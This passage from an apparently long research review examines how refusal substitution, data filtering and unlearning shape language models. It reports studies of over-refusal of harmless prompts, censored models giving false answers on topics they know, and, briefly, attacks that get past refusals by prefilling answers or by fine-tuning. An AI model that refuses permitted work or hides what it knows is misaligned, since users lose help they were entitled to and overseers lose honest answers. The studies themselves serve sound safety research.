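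|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | | |
| Topic | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Safety and topic | 92.2% | 8.0% | 50% |

Only the 37 percent figure differs significantly from an even split. Xu and colleagues suggest that people disliked the topic filter because it changed the subject so often. But the chatbot with both filters changed the subject just as often, and people did not like it any less. Xu and colleagues could not explain this, so it is uncertain how much avoiding these subjects puts people off. The benefit in the adversarial dialogues is less surprising, since the people who wrote them had been encouraged to ask about sensitive subjects.

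These filters ran outside the chatbot. If a developer used the topic filter for refusal substitution instead, a model that copied it perfectly would refuse most questions about politics. Even the safety filter could cause avoidance. Suppose it flagged 9.6 percent of the answers to every question on these subjects, and a tenth of the remaining answers began with the same word, the most common one. A model using greedy decoding would then refuse every question, because the refusal's first word becomes the most likely one once more than about 9.1 percent of answers are flagged.

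### Filters that flag some groups more often

If a filter flags text about one group more often than text about others, deleting the flagged text makes that group rarer in the training data, while replacing it with refusals attaches more refusals to the group. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured how unequal the flagging is. They identified the people named in five samples of about 103,000 English web pages from Common Crawl. They sorted these people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

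| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mainly sexual terms | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Word list, hate speech | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
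| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Under each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the most mentions. Men lost more mentions under the two quality filters, but those filters kept most of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged.

Some of the flagging is plainly mistaken. One of the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech list is "married to", which could appear in any biography. Other removals may be what a developer wants. For example, pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not in the top five for Western women in the full samples.

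These differences would affect substitution more than deletion. If the sexual word list flagged conversations at the rates in the table, deletion would reduce mentions of Western women by only about 2 percent relative to mentions of Western men. After substitution, a perfect learner would refuse prompts about Western women about 80 percent more often than prompts about Western men (4.2 against 2.3 percent). Greedy decoding would usually hide both rates, because each is well below the threshold for refusing. The danger is greater for narrower subjects that a filter flags heavily, such as transgender people in the earlier study by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues.

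Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people listed in a database derived from Wikidata. They did not train models on the filtered text, so their results show bias in the filters but not whether that bias leads models to refuse.

Studies of refusals show unequal treatment but don't trace it to a filter. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, found a higher refusal rate for harmless prompts mentioning Jewish people. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that refusals of questions about political figures vary with the figure's nationality and the language of the question. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. GigaChat and YandexGPT, two Russian models, refused very often in Russian, while GPT and Claude refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Such patterns could come from biased filtering, deliberate policy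 or gaps in a model's knowledge.

### Telling silence from ignorance

A refusal doesn't show whether a model lacks an answer or is withholding one. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, some apparent refusals were statements that the model did not know the politician it was asked about.

One test is to have the model use the same understanding in a different task. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. The researchers then asked four of these models to classify the requests by how far each involved organising people. Three models classified them without refusing, and correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the political criticism as not organising anyone, so an inability to tell criticism from organising doesn't explain their refusals. The fourth model, Doubao, refused 62 of the 432 classification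 requests, all of them about political organising in China.

That test shows that a model understands a request, but not that it knows the relevant facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 factual questions, ten times each, on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models often answered falsely but sometimes gave correct details, which they could hardly have done without having learned them.

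The researchers also asked the models to judge whether their own answers were false, and the models did this almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, were about as accurate even though the researchers had trained them on unrelated subjects. This is strong evidence that the models had learned the answers to these questions but withheld them. However, the researchers had favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over those they always refused, and the models may not have learned the answers to the questions they always refused.

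Another test is how quickly the answers return with training. A model that starts answering correctly after training on unrelated material must already have known the answers, because that material could not have taught them. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this happened to models that had supposedly forgotten information. The test is less informative when the answers don't return, since the knowledge may only be harder to recover.

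### Training a model to say "I don't know"

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove chosen information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Some train the model to answer "I don't know". Researchers can compare the resulting model with one that never learned the facts, which makes unlearning a close test of how substitution differs from deletion.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, so no model could have known about them beforehand. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on all 4,000 pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They also fine-tuned fresh copies without those authors, which amounts to deleting them from the training data.

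One of the four unlearning methods tested retained the questions about authors the model was meant to forget, but replaced each answer with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer". It also kept training the model on real answers about the other authors. This is refusal substitution, except that the model had already learned the original answers.

To see what a model still knew, the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers, whatever it would actually have said. For each question they calculated a *truth ratio*:

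$$R=\frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer}\mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{right answer}\mid \text{question})^{1/\text{length}}}$$

The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because they have more tokens. One question is what genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and one wrong answer is romance. A model that has learned to say "I do not know" but still retains the fact will tend to give historical fiction a higher probability than a model that lacks it would, so its ratio will be lower.

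The researchers then used a statistical test to compare the ratios with those of the model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. None of the four methods passed when the models had to forget just two authors, even with twice as much training. With only 40 questions, the test could easily have missed a small difference, so the remaining difference was probably large. When the models had to forget more authors, some methods came closer to matching a model that had never trained on them, but only by making the models much less useful.

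*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) defines the same standard in terms of uncertainty. For example, a model has forgotten where someone was born if it is as uncertain among the possible towns as a model trained without that fact. The paper also treats refusal as a sign of forgetting, because a well-behaved model should admit when it doesn't know. But if a developer trains the model to refuse, its refusal is no longer evidence that it has forgotten.

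*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) provides further evidence that knowledge can survive training a model to say "I don't know". On TOFU's hardest task, which covers 20 authors, this training alone scored 61.27 for forgetting. Adding a second method that acts on the knowledge itself raised the score above 80 and slightly increased the model's usefulness.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that a model trained to suppress an answer without learning a replacement may invent other answers. Its method therefore suppresses the answer and teaches the refusal separately. To teach the refusal, it uses a second copy of the model, told to treat the answer as unknown, to guide the first. The copy tends to complete the forgotten answer once a response contains part of it, so the method blocks the answer's tokens.

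The form of the refusal matters too. *R-TOFU* (2025) adapts the test to models that reason before answering and compares two ways of training them to say "I don't know". Training on reasoning that leads plausibly to uncertainty scored 0.60 on average, compared with 0.48 for training on reasoning that contains a flat refusal.

### How far the ignorance spreads

TOFU tested the damage to other knowledge at three distances from the invented authors a model was trained to forget. Training that pushed the model away from the right answers sharply reduced its performance on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on general facts about the world. TOFU does not report the same breakdown for "I don't know" training, so the pattern may not carry over to refusals.

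Singh and colleagues do train models towards a fixed reply, "No idea". They explain why the usual loss, which makes large corrections when a refusal is improbable, can cause wider damage. Let *q* be the probability the model currently gives to the next token of that reply. The total size of the correction to the model's token scores is

$$\text{usual loss: } 2(1-q)\qquad\qquad \text{their loss: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

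If *q* starts at 0.01, the usual loss gives a correction of 1.98, while theirs gives about 0.05. Part of the training is meant to keep the model's other answers unchanged, but it has no effect at first because those answers haven't changed yet. The usual loss therefore changes the model a lot before anything protects its other abilities. In their experiment, the model's general answers got worse and did not recover. Refusal substitution in fine-tuning normally uses the same loss, so it could cause similar damage when refusals are very unlikely at the start.

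With the gentler loss, the model's general answers stayed almost as good as before, and further training on other subjects mostly did not bring back the forgotten facts. Depending on the loss, training on a fixed refusal can therefore do more than stop a model from answering.

Singh and colleagues also warn that asking a question in only one way overstates how much a model has forgotten. When they used 15 paraphrases and counted a fact as known if the model got any of them right, measured knowledge after unlearning rose by up to 43 percent. Some of the increase probably comes from extra chances to guess correctly, since measured knowledge in the original model also rose by 31 percent.

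### Political subjects in Chinese models

Some topic avoidance is deliberate. Rules that took effect in China in August 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10 to 60 percent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 percent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't fully explain it.

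Besides refusals, inaccurate answers were another form of avoidance. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of the subject by writing requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changing only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

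| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from American companies | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The American models also refused more when the setting was China, perhaps because political organising there can put the user at risk. The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to organise people. Even when the activity supported the government, they refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise others, compared with 23.6 percent of requests to express an opinion.

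*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "hard" censorship, a complete refusal, from "soft" censorship, an evasive answer. Studies that count only refusals miss soft censorship. In Liu and colleagues' tests, evasive answers made up 23 percent of the Chinese models' responses to political requests in Chinese, but 2 percent of their responses to those in English.

### Training data or an outside filter?

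A company can run a filter outside its model, train the model to avoid a subject, or do both. A user of a chat service can't easily tell which, and Liu and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish the effects of a filter from those of training.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still avoids political subjects when people run it on their own machines, without any outside filter from the company's service. They gave it 30 questions on each of 96 subjects that are sensitive in China, and it avoided every question on 66 of them. It usually skipped its normal reasoning and gave a stock answer praising the Chinese government's position. In their larger collection of 10,030 avoided questions, only 2.7 percent of the responses were explicit refusals.

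Most of this behaviour seems to come from later training rather than pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, avoided 13.4 percent of the same 10,030 questions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 avoided. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs avoided at most 0.3 percent. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites this work as showing that the avoidance transfers to models trained this way, but the measured rates are close to zero.

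Naseh and colleagues then tested how many examples it takes to create topic avoidance. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus ten questions about Taiwan, and tested it on 200 new ones.

| Answers to the ten Taiwan questions | New Taiwan questions avoided |
|---|---|
| R1's stock political answers, questions chosen at random | 82.0% |
| R1's stock political answers, questions chosen for variety | 84.5% |
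| One fixed refusal | 98.5% |

Ten canned refusals, about 1 percent of the data, were enough to make the model avoid nearly the whole subject of Taiwan. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise. The added examples were also probably the only ones about Taiwan, so nothing in the fine-tuning data showed the model that it could answer such questions. A filter that flagged every conversation on a subject would create the same situation.

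As the researchers added more of the stock answers, the model also avoided more questions on other subjects sensitive in China, and more often skipped its reasoning on unrelated science questions. R1 itself tends to skip its reasoning on political questions, which would make sense if DeepSeek had trained it on stock answers without reasoning. But this behavior doesn't show whether the company replaced existing answers or wrote new examples.

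Filters outside the model can also cause refusals. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a test of eight models from Chinese providers on questions about companies' financial documents. Content filters caused 18 persistent refusals in 23,736 attempts, mainly when the documents mentioned Chinese political leaders. Refusals depended on which service the testers used to reach the model, so the paper recommends reporting them for each combination of model and service.

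Pretraining data can also bias a model's answers without any instruction to avoid a subject. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu likewise found more refusals in Chinese than in English in all the models they could compare. But the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models, so pretraining data probably explain only part of the avoidance.

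## Giving reasons, rewriting answers and tagging instead of a fixed refusal

A fixed refusal replaces everything the filter removes with the same response. It shows that the filter flagged something, but not what was wrong or what a good answer would have looked like. Developers can restore some of that information in several ways.

| What fills the gap | What the training data regain |
|---|---|
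| A reason for refusing | What is wrong with the request |
| An answer rewritten to be safe | The harmless part of the answer |
| Other harmless text on the same subject | The subject's share of the data |
| The original text with a warning tag | The whole text and the filter's verdict on it |

### Refusing with a reason

Many refusals in training data combine a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim tested the two parts separately. They fine-tuned four base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts with safe answers. A larger model edited the 256 answers to keep the stock sentence, the reason or both. In another version, the reason named the specific activity requested, for instance "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "Engaging in this kind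 of behavior is illegal."

The table shows the share of harmless XSTest prompts that each model answered.

| Answers to the 256 harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Stock sentence alone | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Reason alone | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Reason that names the request | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

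Dropping the stock refusal sentence and training on reasons alone made every model answer far more harmless prompts. For example, Llama gave instructions when asked how to blow up a balloon, whereas the version trained on both the stock sentence and reasons declined, saying it could not explain anything that might cause damage. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama trained on reasons alone replied that this was illegal and dangerous, withholding instructions without saying that it was refusing.

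Specific reasons helped more. Reasons that avoided naming the request produced compliance of 60 to 69 percent, about 13 points lower on average than reasons that named it. A specific reason excludes some of the crude rules that a model could infer from a bare refusal. If the stated reason is that counterfeiting is illegal, the model has less basis for inferring that the word "money" is the problem.

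Safety fell only slightly. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, no model in any of these versions complied with more than 6 percent of requests. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, models trained on specific reasons complied with 5 to 8 percent of requests, compared with 0 to 3 percent for those trained on both parts. When GPT-5.1 replaced Llama 3.3 as the judge on the same kind of test, the rate for the specific-reason models was only 1 or 2 percent, so much of the apparent drop in safety depends on the judge. On four further safety tests that included jailbreaks, models trained on reasons alone complied about one percentage point less often than models trained on both parts.

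General abilities changed little on average, but scores on individual tests changed more. Qwen solved 69 percent of school maths problems after training on reasons and 82 percent after training on stock sentences, while Gemma and Mistral did better with reasons.

Kim and Kim also got the effect without any training. With two safety examples in the prompt, Llama answered 81 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts when the examples gave only reasons, and 52 percent when they began with a stock sentence. However, these experiments only compare substitutes with each other, so they don't show how giving reasons compares with deletion.

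### Why the first words matter so much

When Kim and Kim moved the stock sentence from the beginning of the answer to the middle, Llama's compliance on XSTest rose from 39 to 58 percent, and it rose to 60 percent when they moved the sentence to the end. The other three models also improved, by 8 to 24 points.

The opening sentence does not have to be a refusal. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" in front of each reason, Llama's compliance fell from 71 to 44 percent, and the other models' compliance fell by 11 to 20 points. In the safety examples, the phrase followed only harmful prompts, so it could serve as the start of a refusal just as well as an apology could.

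A likely explanation is that the models used greedy decoding, which favours a shared opening over those of helpful answers, which vary. Reasons have no shared opening. The entropy of Llama's first token on XSTest prompts is consistent with this explanation. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and it was 0.25 after training on both parts and 0.84 after training on reasons alone.

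Varying the stock sentence should then help. With fifteen different phrasings, compliance rose from 39 to 55 percent for Llama and from 49 to 63 percent for Mistral, but only from 37 to 43 percent for Qwen, and it stayed at 44 percent for Gemma. Shared openings therefore can't explain the whole effect. Running the same models with ordinary sampling would help show how much of the effect comes from decoding.

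In another experiment, Kim and Kim found that models also learn to associate refusals with particular words. They chose five words that appear in both harmful and harmless prompts: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". In each training set, they added a stock sentence only to the answers whose prompts contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The other answers gave only reasons. They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts for each word.

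Averaged over the four models, compliance fell by 17 points on prompts with the chosen word and by 6 points on prompts with the other four. In all twenty combinations of model and word, the version trained with stock sentences after that word had the lowest compliance on it, or tied for the lowest. With 50 prompts, one such result could easily be luck, but twenty in the same direction could not. Some of the published drops are less specific to the chosen word than they look, though. Llama's compliance on "money" prompts fell from 60 to 36 percent when "money" was the chosen word, but also to 42 percent when any other word was chosen.

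### Is a bare refusal better than an explained one?

Three of the four models over-refused more when a reason followed the stock sentence than when the sentence stood alone. This is odd, because if reasons help, adding one should not increase over-refusal.

A language model writes from left to right, so it has already refused by the time it reaches the reason. That explains why adding a reason did little good, but not why it did harm. The harm was not consistent across models. From the start, Qwen2.5 7B did better with the reason than without it. So did Llama 3.1 70B, which answered 38 percent of harmless prompts after training on the refusal alone and 50 percent after training on the refusal with a reason.

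More safety data reversed the order for the smaller Llama as well.

| Safety examples, Llama 3.1 8B | Stock sentence alone | Stock sentence, then reason | Reason alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 39% | 71% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 36% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 35% | 70% |

With 2,048 examples, the bare refusal gave the worst result in all four models. A developer who replaces thousands of flagged answers with refusals is closer to the bottom row than the top one, so the small advantage of a bare refusal is not a reason to use one.

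Bianchi and colleagues found that over-refusal grows with the number of refusals in the training data. In the table, it grew steeply with bare refusals, slightly with explained ones and hardly at all with reasons alone. Reasons alone did not prevent it completely, since compliance fell from 68 to 60 percent for Gemma and from 65 to 54 percent for Qwen as the number of reasons grew.

Length does not explain the advantage of reasons. A reason cut down to its first sentence is about as long as a stock refusal, and models trained on these short reasons still answered 69 to 74 percent of the harmless prompts.

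### Answers rewritten to fit the request

Explaining a refusal still leaves the user without an answer. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, rewrites the answer instead. A model first answers a harmful prompt, then criticises its own answer using a written principle and revises it. The developer trains the model on the revised answers, then on AI judgements about which of two answers is better. One aim was to get harmless answers that engage with a request instead of evading it.

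OpenAI later built a similar aim into the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which someone asks for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused in one sentence when the user asked for the same details more bluntly. The researchers conclude that o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the answer.

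Their method, called safe completion, starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal with a brief reason and an alternative. The developers produce these examples by giving a model the prompt together with OpenAI's written safety policy. They then remove the policy from the prompt and train a new model on the examples, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it.

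In the second stage, reinforcement learning, each response earns a reward of

$$r = h \times s,$$

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something else. The following scores are invented to show how the formula treats different responses to a dangerous request.

| Response | *h* | *s* | Reward |
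|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canned refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Fuller advice with a minor lapse | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A canned refusal receives almost no reward, even though it is perfectly safe. The last row shows that a slightly unsafe answer can receive more reward than a safe one if it is helpful enough, which is a weakness. The experiments are consistent with both effects. Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer when the user's intent was unclear. On openly malicious requests, it broke the policy slightly more often than the other model, but its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful.

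The gain in helpfulness was more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, and small but significant for harmless ones. The large gain is partly due to the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons, and the other model's in 30 percent.

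The evidence on over-refusal is less direct because the main results are helpfulness scores, not refusal rates. The best evidence comes from 620 prompts about dangerous biology, including some harmless ones chosen to detect over-refusal. Helpfulness on these prompts rose by about half a point, with no loss of safety. OpenAI used the method for GPT-5, but it had also changed its policy on wrongdoing, from forbidding anything close to advice or instructions to forbidding answers that would materially help someone do harm. Some of the difference between GPT-5 and older models may come from this more permissive rule rather than from a better way of teaching it.

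Later researchers have tried to get similar responses by steering a model's internal activity while it writes. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests the model refuses, but pushes its refusals towards explanations and alternatives. If it works as intended, the model will still refuse some requests needlessly, but those refusals will be more useful to the user.

### Answers that separate the safe reading from the unsafe one

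The training answers in FalseReject, the dataset of harmless prompts that look harmful, follow a fixed plan. Each first points out that the request could have a safe or an unsafe meaning, then answers the safe one in detail, explains what would be worrying about the unsafe one, and ends with a short summary. This format separates two meanings that a filter would put under a single label.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on about 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 from FalseReject. They did this once with ordinary instructions and once with examples containing long chains of reasoning. The results for Llama 3 8B are typical.

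| Training of Llama 3 8B | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | FalseReject test prompts refused | Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 55.4% | 42.6% | 94.7% |
| With FalseReject | 35.3% | 1.2% | 95.6% |
| Reasoning examples | 1.7% | 2.7% | 32.9% |
| With FalseReject | 0% | 0% | 97.8% |

The fall from 42.6 to 1.2 percent overstates how well the method works, because the same procedure produced the training and test prompts. The 20-point fall on OR-Bench better indicates how the model would treat unfamiliar prompts. In both columns, cautious partial answers also count as acceptable, and the training answers are of that kind.

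The last two rows are more surprising. Training on reasoning examples alone left a model that answered almost everything, including most harmful requests. Adding 1,300 answers to harmless prompts then made it safe, probably because each answer also describes the unsafe reading of its prompt and declines to help with it. The model can therefore learn from harmless prompts which requests to refuse.

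The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the baseline models never saw the FalseReject prompts, and matched harmless examples reduce over-refusal even with plain answers. Measuring that effect would require training another model on the same 1,300 prompts with ordinary helpful answers.

### Rewriting whole documents

In pretraining, the text being replaced is usually a web page. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens by having a small language model rewrite pages in twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, with instructions to make each sentence safe when read alone. They made the moral education articles by rewriting the refusal dialogues, which came from the worst pages. The articles separate the reason from the refusal, much as Kim and Kim later did in fine-tuning.

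Each of these additions was followed by less compliance with harmful requests, but the evidence on over-refusal is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no loss on PHTest. *Beyond Safe Data* tested their released model, SafeLM, on 300 ordinary Alpaca requests, and it responded helpfully to 88.7 percent of them, compared with 93.7 percent for a model with ordinary safety training. SafeLM also satisfied 13 percent of the prompts in a test of following precise instructions, compared with 27 percent for the other model. Rewriting may not be the cause, because the two models had different fine-tuning data and SafeLM had about six times as much pretraining. SafeLM also gave a reason when it refused to design a diaper advertisement, so a model can learn to give reasons without learning when they apply.

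Rewriting can restore too much as well as too little. *Beyond Safe Data* uses an artificial world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause good or bad outcomes. It treats a statement such as "this drug causes heart failure" as harmless, since a patient may need to know it. It counts a statement as harmful only if it goes from a bad outcome to a drug that would cause it. The paper then pretrains small models from scratch on different versions of the data and teaches all of them to refuse harmful questions.

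The researchers tried to get past the refusals by writing the first word of the models' answers or by training the models further on harmless data. The table shows how often the models then answered harmful questions.

| Treatment of the pretraining data | Attack by starting the answer | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful statements deleted | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Harmful statements rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
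| Safety verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Deletion did not remove the knowledge, because a model that has learned what each drug does can often infer which drug would cause a particular harm. Rewriting did worse than deletion, because a warning about the danger of causing heart failure with a certain drug still names the drug.

This seems to contradict the results of Maini and colleagues, who found that rewriting helped and deletion did not. But they mostly measured how readily a model goes along with harmful requests, whereas the artificial-world experiment measures access to particular facts. The two results fit the hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* that deletion works better against precise knowledge than against bad tendencies. They also suggest that rewriting is better suited to pages with a harmful attitude, such as a racist joke, than to pages with harmful facts, such as a recipe for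 a poison.

### Replacing a document with another on the same subject

A developer can also keep a subject in the training data by replacing deleted text with different text from the same field, for instance replacing a page on making a virus more infectious with one on how vaccines work. In the earlier invented dataset, deletion cut the share of sensitive but legitimate prompts from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. If the developer instead replaced each flagged harmless example with another of the same kind, and the 5,000 harmful ones with harmless examples in their original proportions, the share would be 10.5 percent. This is slightly above the original share because the data would no longer contain any harmful prompts.

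Replacement serves the same purpose as the weighting OpenAI used for DALL-E 2, but it still works when the filter has removed everything on a subject, as long as harmless text on that subject exists elsewhere.

The artificial drug world shows why a developer might want this. *Beyond Safe Data* tested another version of the data with every mention of a bad outcome deleted, including the harmless ones. Both attacks then almost always failed, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 percent. New text about the same drugs could restore some of that accuracy. It could also make the harmful answers available again, since the model had inferred them from harmless statements. Replacement also gives a model no examples of how to respond to a harmful prompt, so the developer still has to teach that separately.

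### Tags that keep the filter's verdict

Deletion, substitution and rewriting all discard the original text. Tagging keeps the text and records that the filter flagged it. A tag resembles the missingness indicators that statisticians add to incomplete data to mark missing values, except that the tagged text is still present. A chatbot also has to predict the tag, whereas an analyst supplies the indicator when using a statistical model.

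That prediction is useful. If a tag follows each flagged text, a perfect learner predicts the tag with a probability equal to the share of similar texts that the filter flagged. The model still copies the filter, including its mistakes, but a developer can inspect the probability, and no refusal has replaced the answer.

Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at about 5 percent of positions, chosen at random, in unsafe pages. When the model writes, a decoding method looks one token ahead, discards the half of the candidate texts most likely to lead to the marker, and continues with the most probable of the rest. After further training on mathematics, models with markers in their pretraining data complied with about 8 percent of harmful requests, compared with about 30 percent for models with markers only in their fine-tuning data.

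A marker in a random place may come before the text it is meant to judge. *Beyond Safe Data* instead inserts a verdict after every passage of up to 100 words, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, and ends the document after an "unsafe" verdict. The model thus learns to check what it has just written and to stop if it is unsafe, without a special decoding method. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained this way recognised 91 percent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 percent for one that saw the verdicts only in fine-tuning. It also raised more false alarms, with a precision of 95 percent compared with 98 percent.

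Those false alarms did not cause noticeable over-refusal. The model responded helpfully to 96 percent of the 300 Alpaca requests, slightly more than the model with ordinary safety training. But its safety depended on the developer keeping some control over any later training. When users could fine-tune the model on harmful examples and run it however they liked, it complied with 79.5 percent of harmful requests, up from 7 percent.

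### Refusals whose strength can change later

The refusal tokens of Jain and colleagues apply the same idea to answers and let the developer change later how readily the model refuses.

Jain and colleagues tested the markers on CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline for reasons such as a false premise, missing information or danger. The dataset also has 379 harmless test requests that closely resemble those. The table shows how many of the harmless requests Llama 3 8B refused before anyone adjusted a threshold.

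| Training data | No marker | One refusal marker | One marker per reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 31.8% | 32.9% | |
| Refusals and some matched harmless requests | 18.2% | 13.3% | 11.6% |

The marker did not reduce over-refusal until the data included matched harmless examples. This would be expected if a tag preserves the filter's classifications without correcting them. A developer can use the tag to choose how cautiously to act on a doubtful classification, but the tag can't teach a model to distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one that resembles it.

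Using a separate marker for each reason to refuse preserves more information than using one marker for all refusals. When the researchers made the model readier to refuse in the two categories where it refused too little, needless refusals rose only from 11.6 to 11.9 percent. With a single marker, a comparable adjustment raised them to 22.8 percent. A developer could use separate markers to relax refusals about medicine, for example, without relaxing those about weapons.

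The model does not always follow the marker. In one test, it answered after 29 of 1,048 refusal markers and refused after 46 of 323 answer markers. Many of the answers after refusal markers were sensible, such as a disclaimer that a language model has no opinions followed by a summary of the evidence. The probabilities also differed from the actual refusal rates, so a developer who wants a particular rate has to measure it on sample prompts.

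### Do unexplained rules shape a model's character?

A more ambitious argument for giving reasons is that a rigid rule may teach a model more than the behaviour it prescribes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document that sets out the values the company wants the model to have, illustrates this risk with a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject. A model that has to follow this rule even when it doesn't help the person might conclude that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

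The argument applies to refusal substitution. Suppose a filter puts the same apology after questions about bombs, contraception and a stranger's rude remark. A motive to avoid anything that might look bad would explain all three refusals, while no account of harm would. A model that learned this motive could behave defensively in situations unrelated to the flagged prompts, perhaps by hiding a mistake or giving a vague answer where a frank one would help.

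Experiments support parts of this argument. *Beyond Safe Data* cites Betley and colleagues (2026), who found that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, so training on specific examples can change a model's general conduct. It also cites Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that a model took misaligned actions much less often when its pretraining data included more text about well-behaved AI systems.

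Neither result concerns unexplained refusals. The argument is that harm arises when a model infers an unflattering motive from a rule given without a reason, and the experiments described here do not test that inference. Kim and Kim's models behaved better after training on reasons, but this doesn't show that they had inferred such a motive without them. "Thank you for asking!" produced much the same over-refusal as an apology, though it suggests no defensive motive. Their stock sentences also affected prompts with the chosen word about three times as much as other prompts, whereas a change of character should have affected all prompts more evenly.

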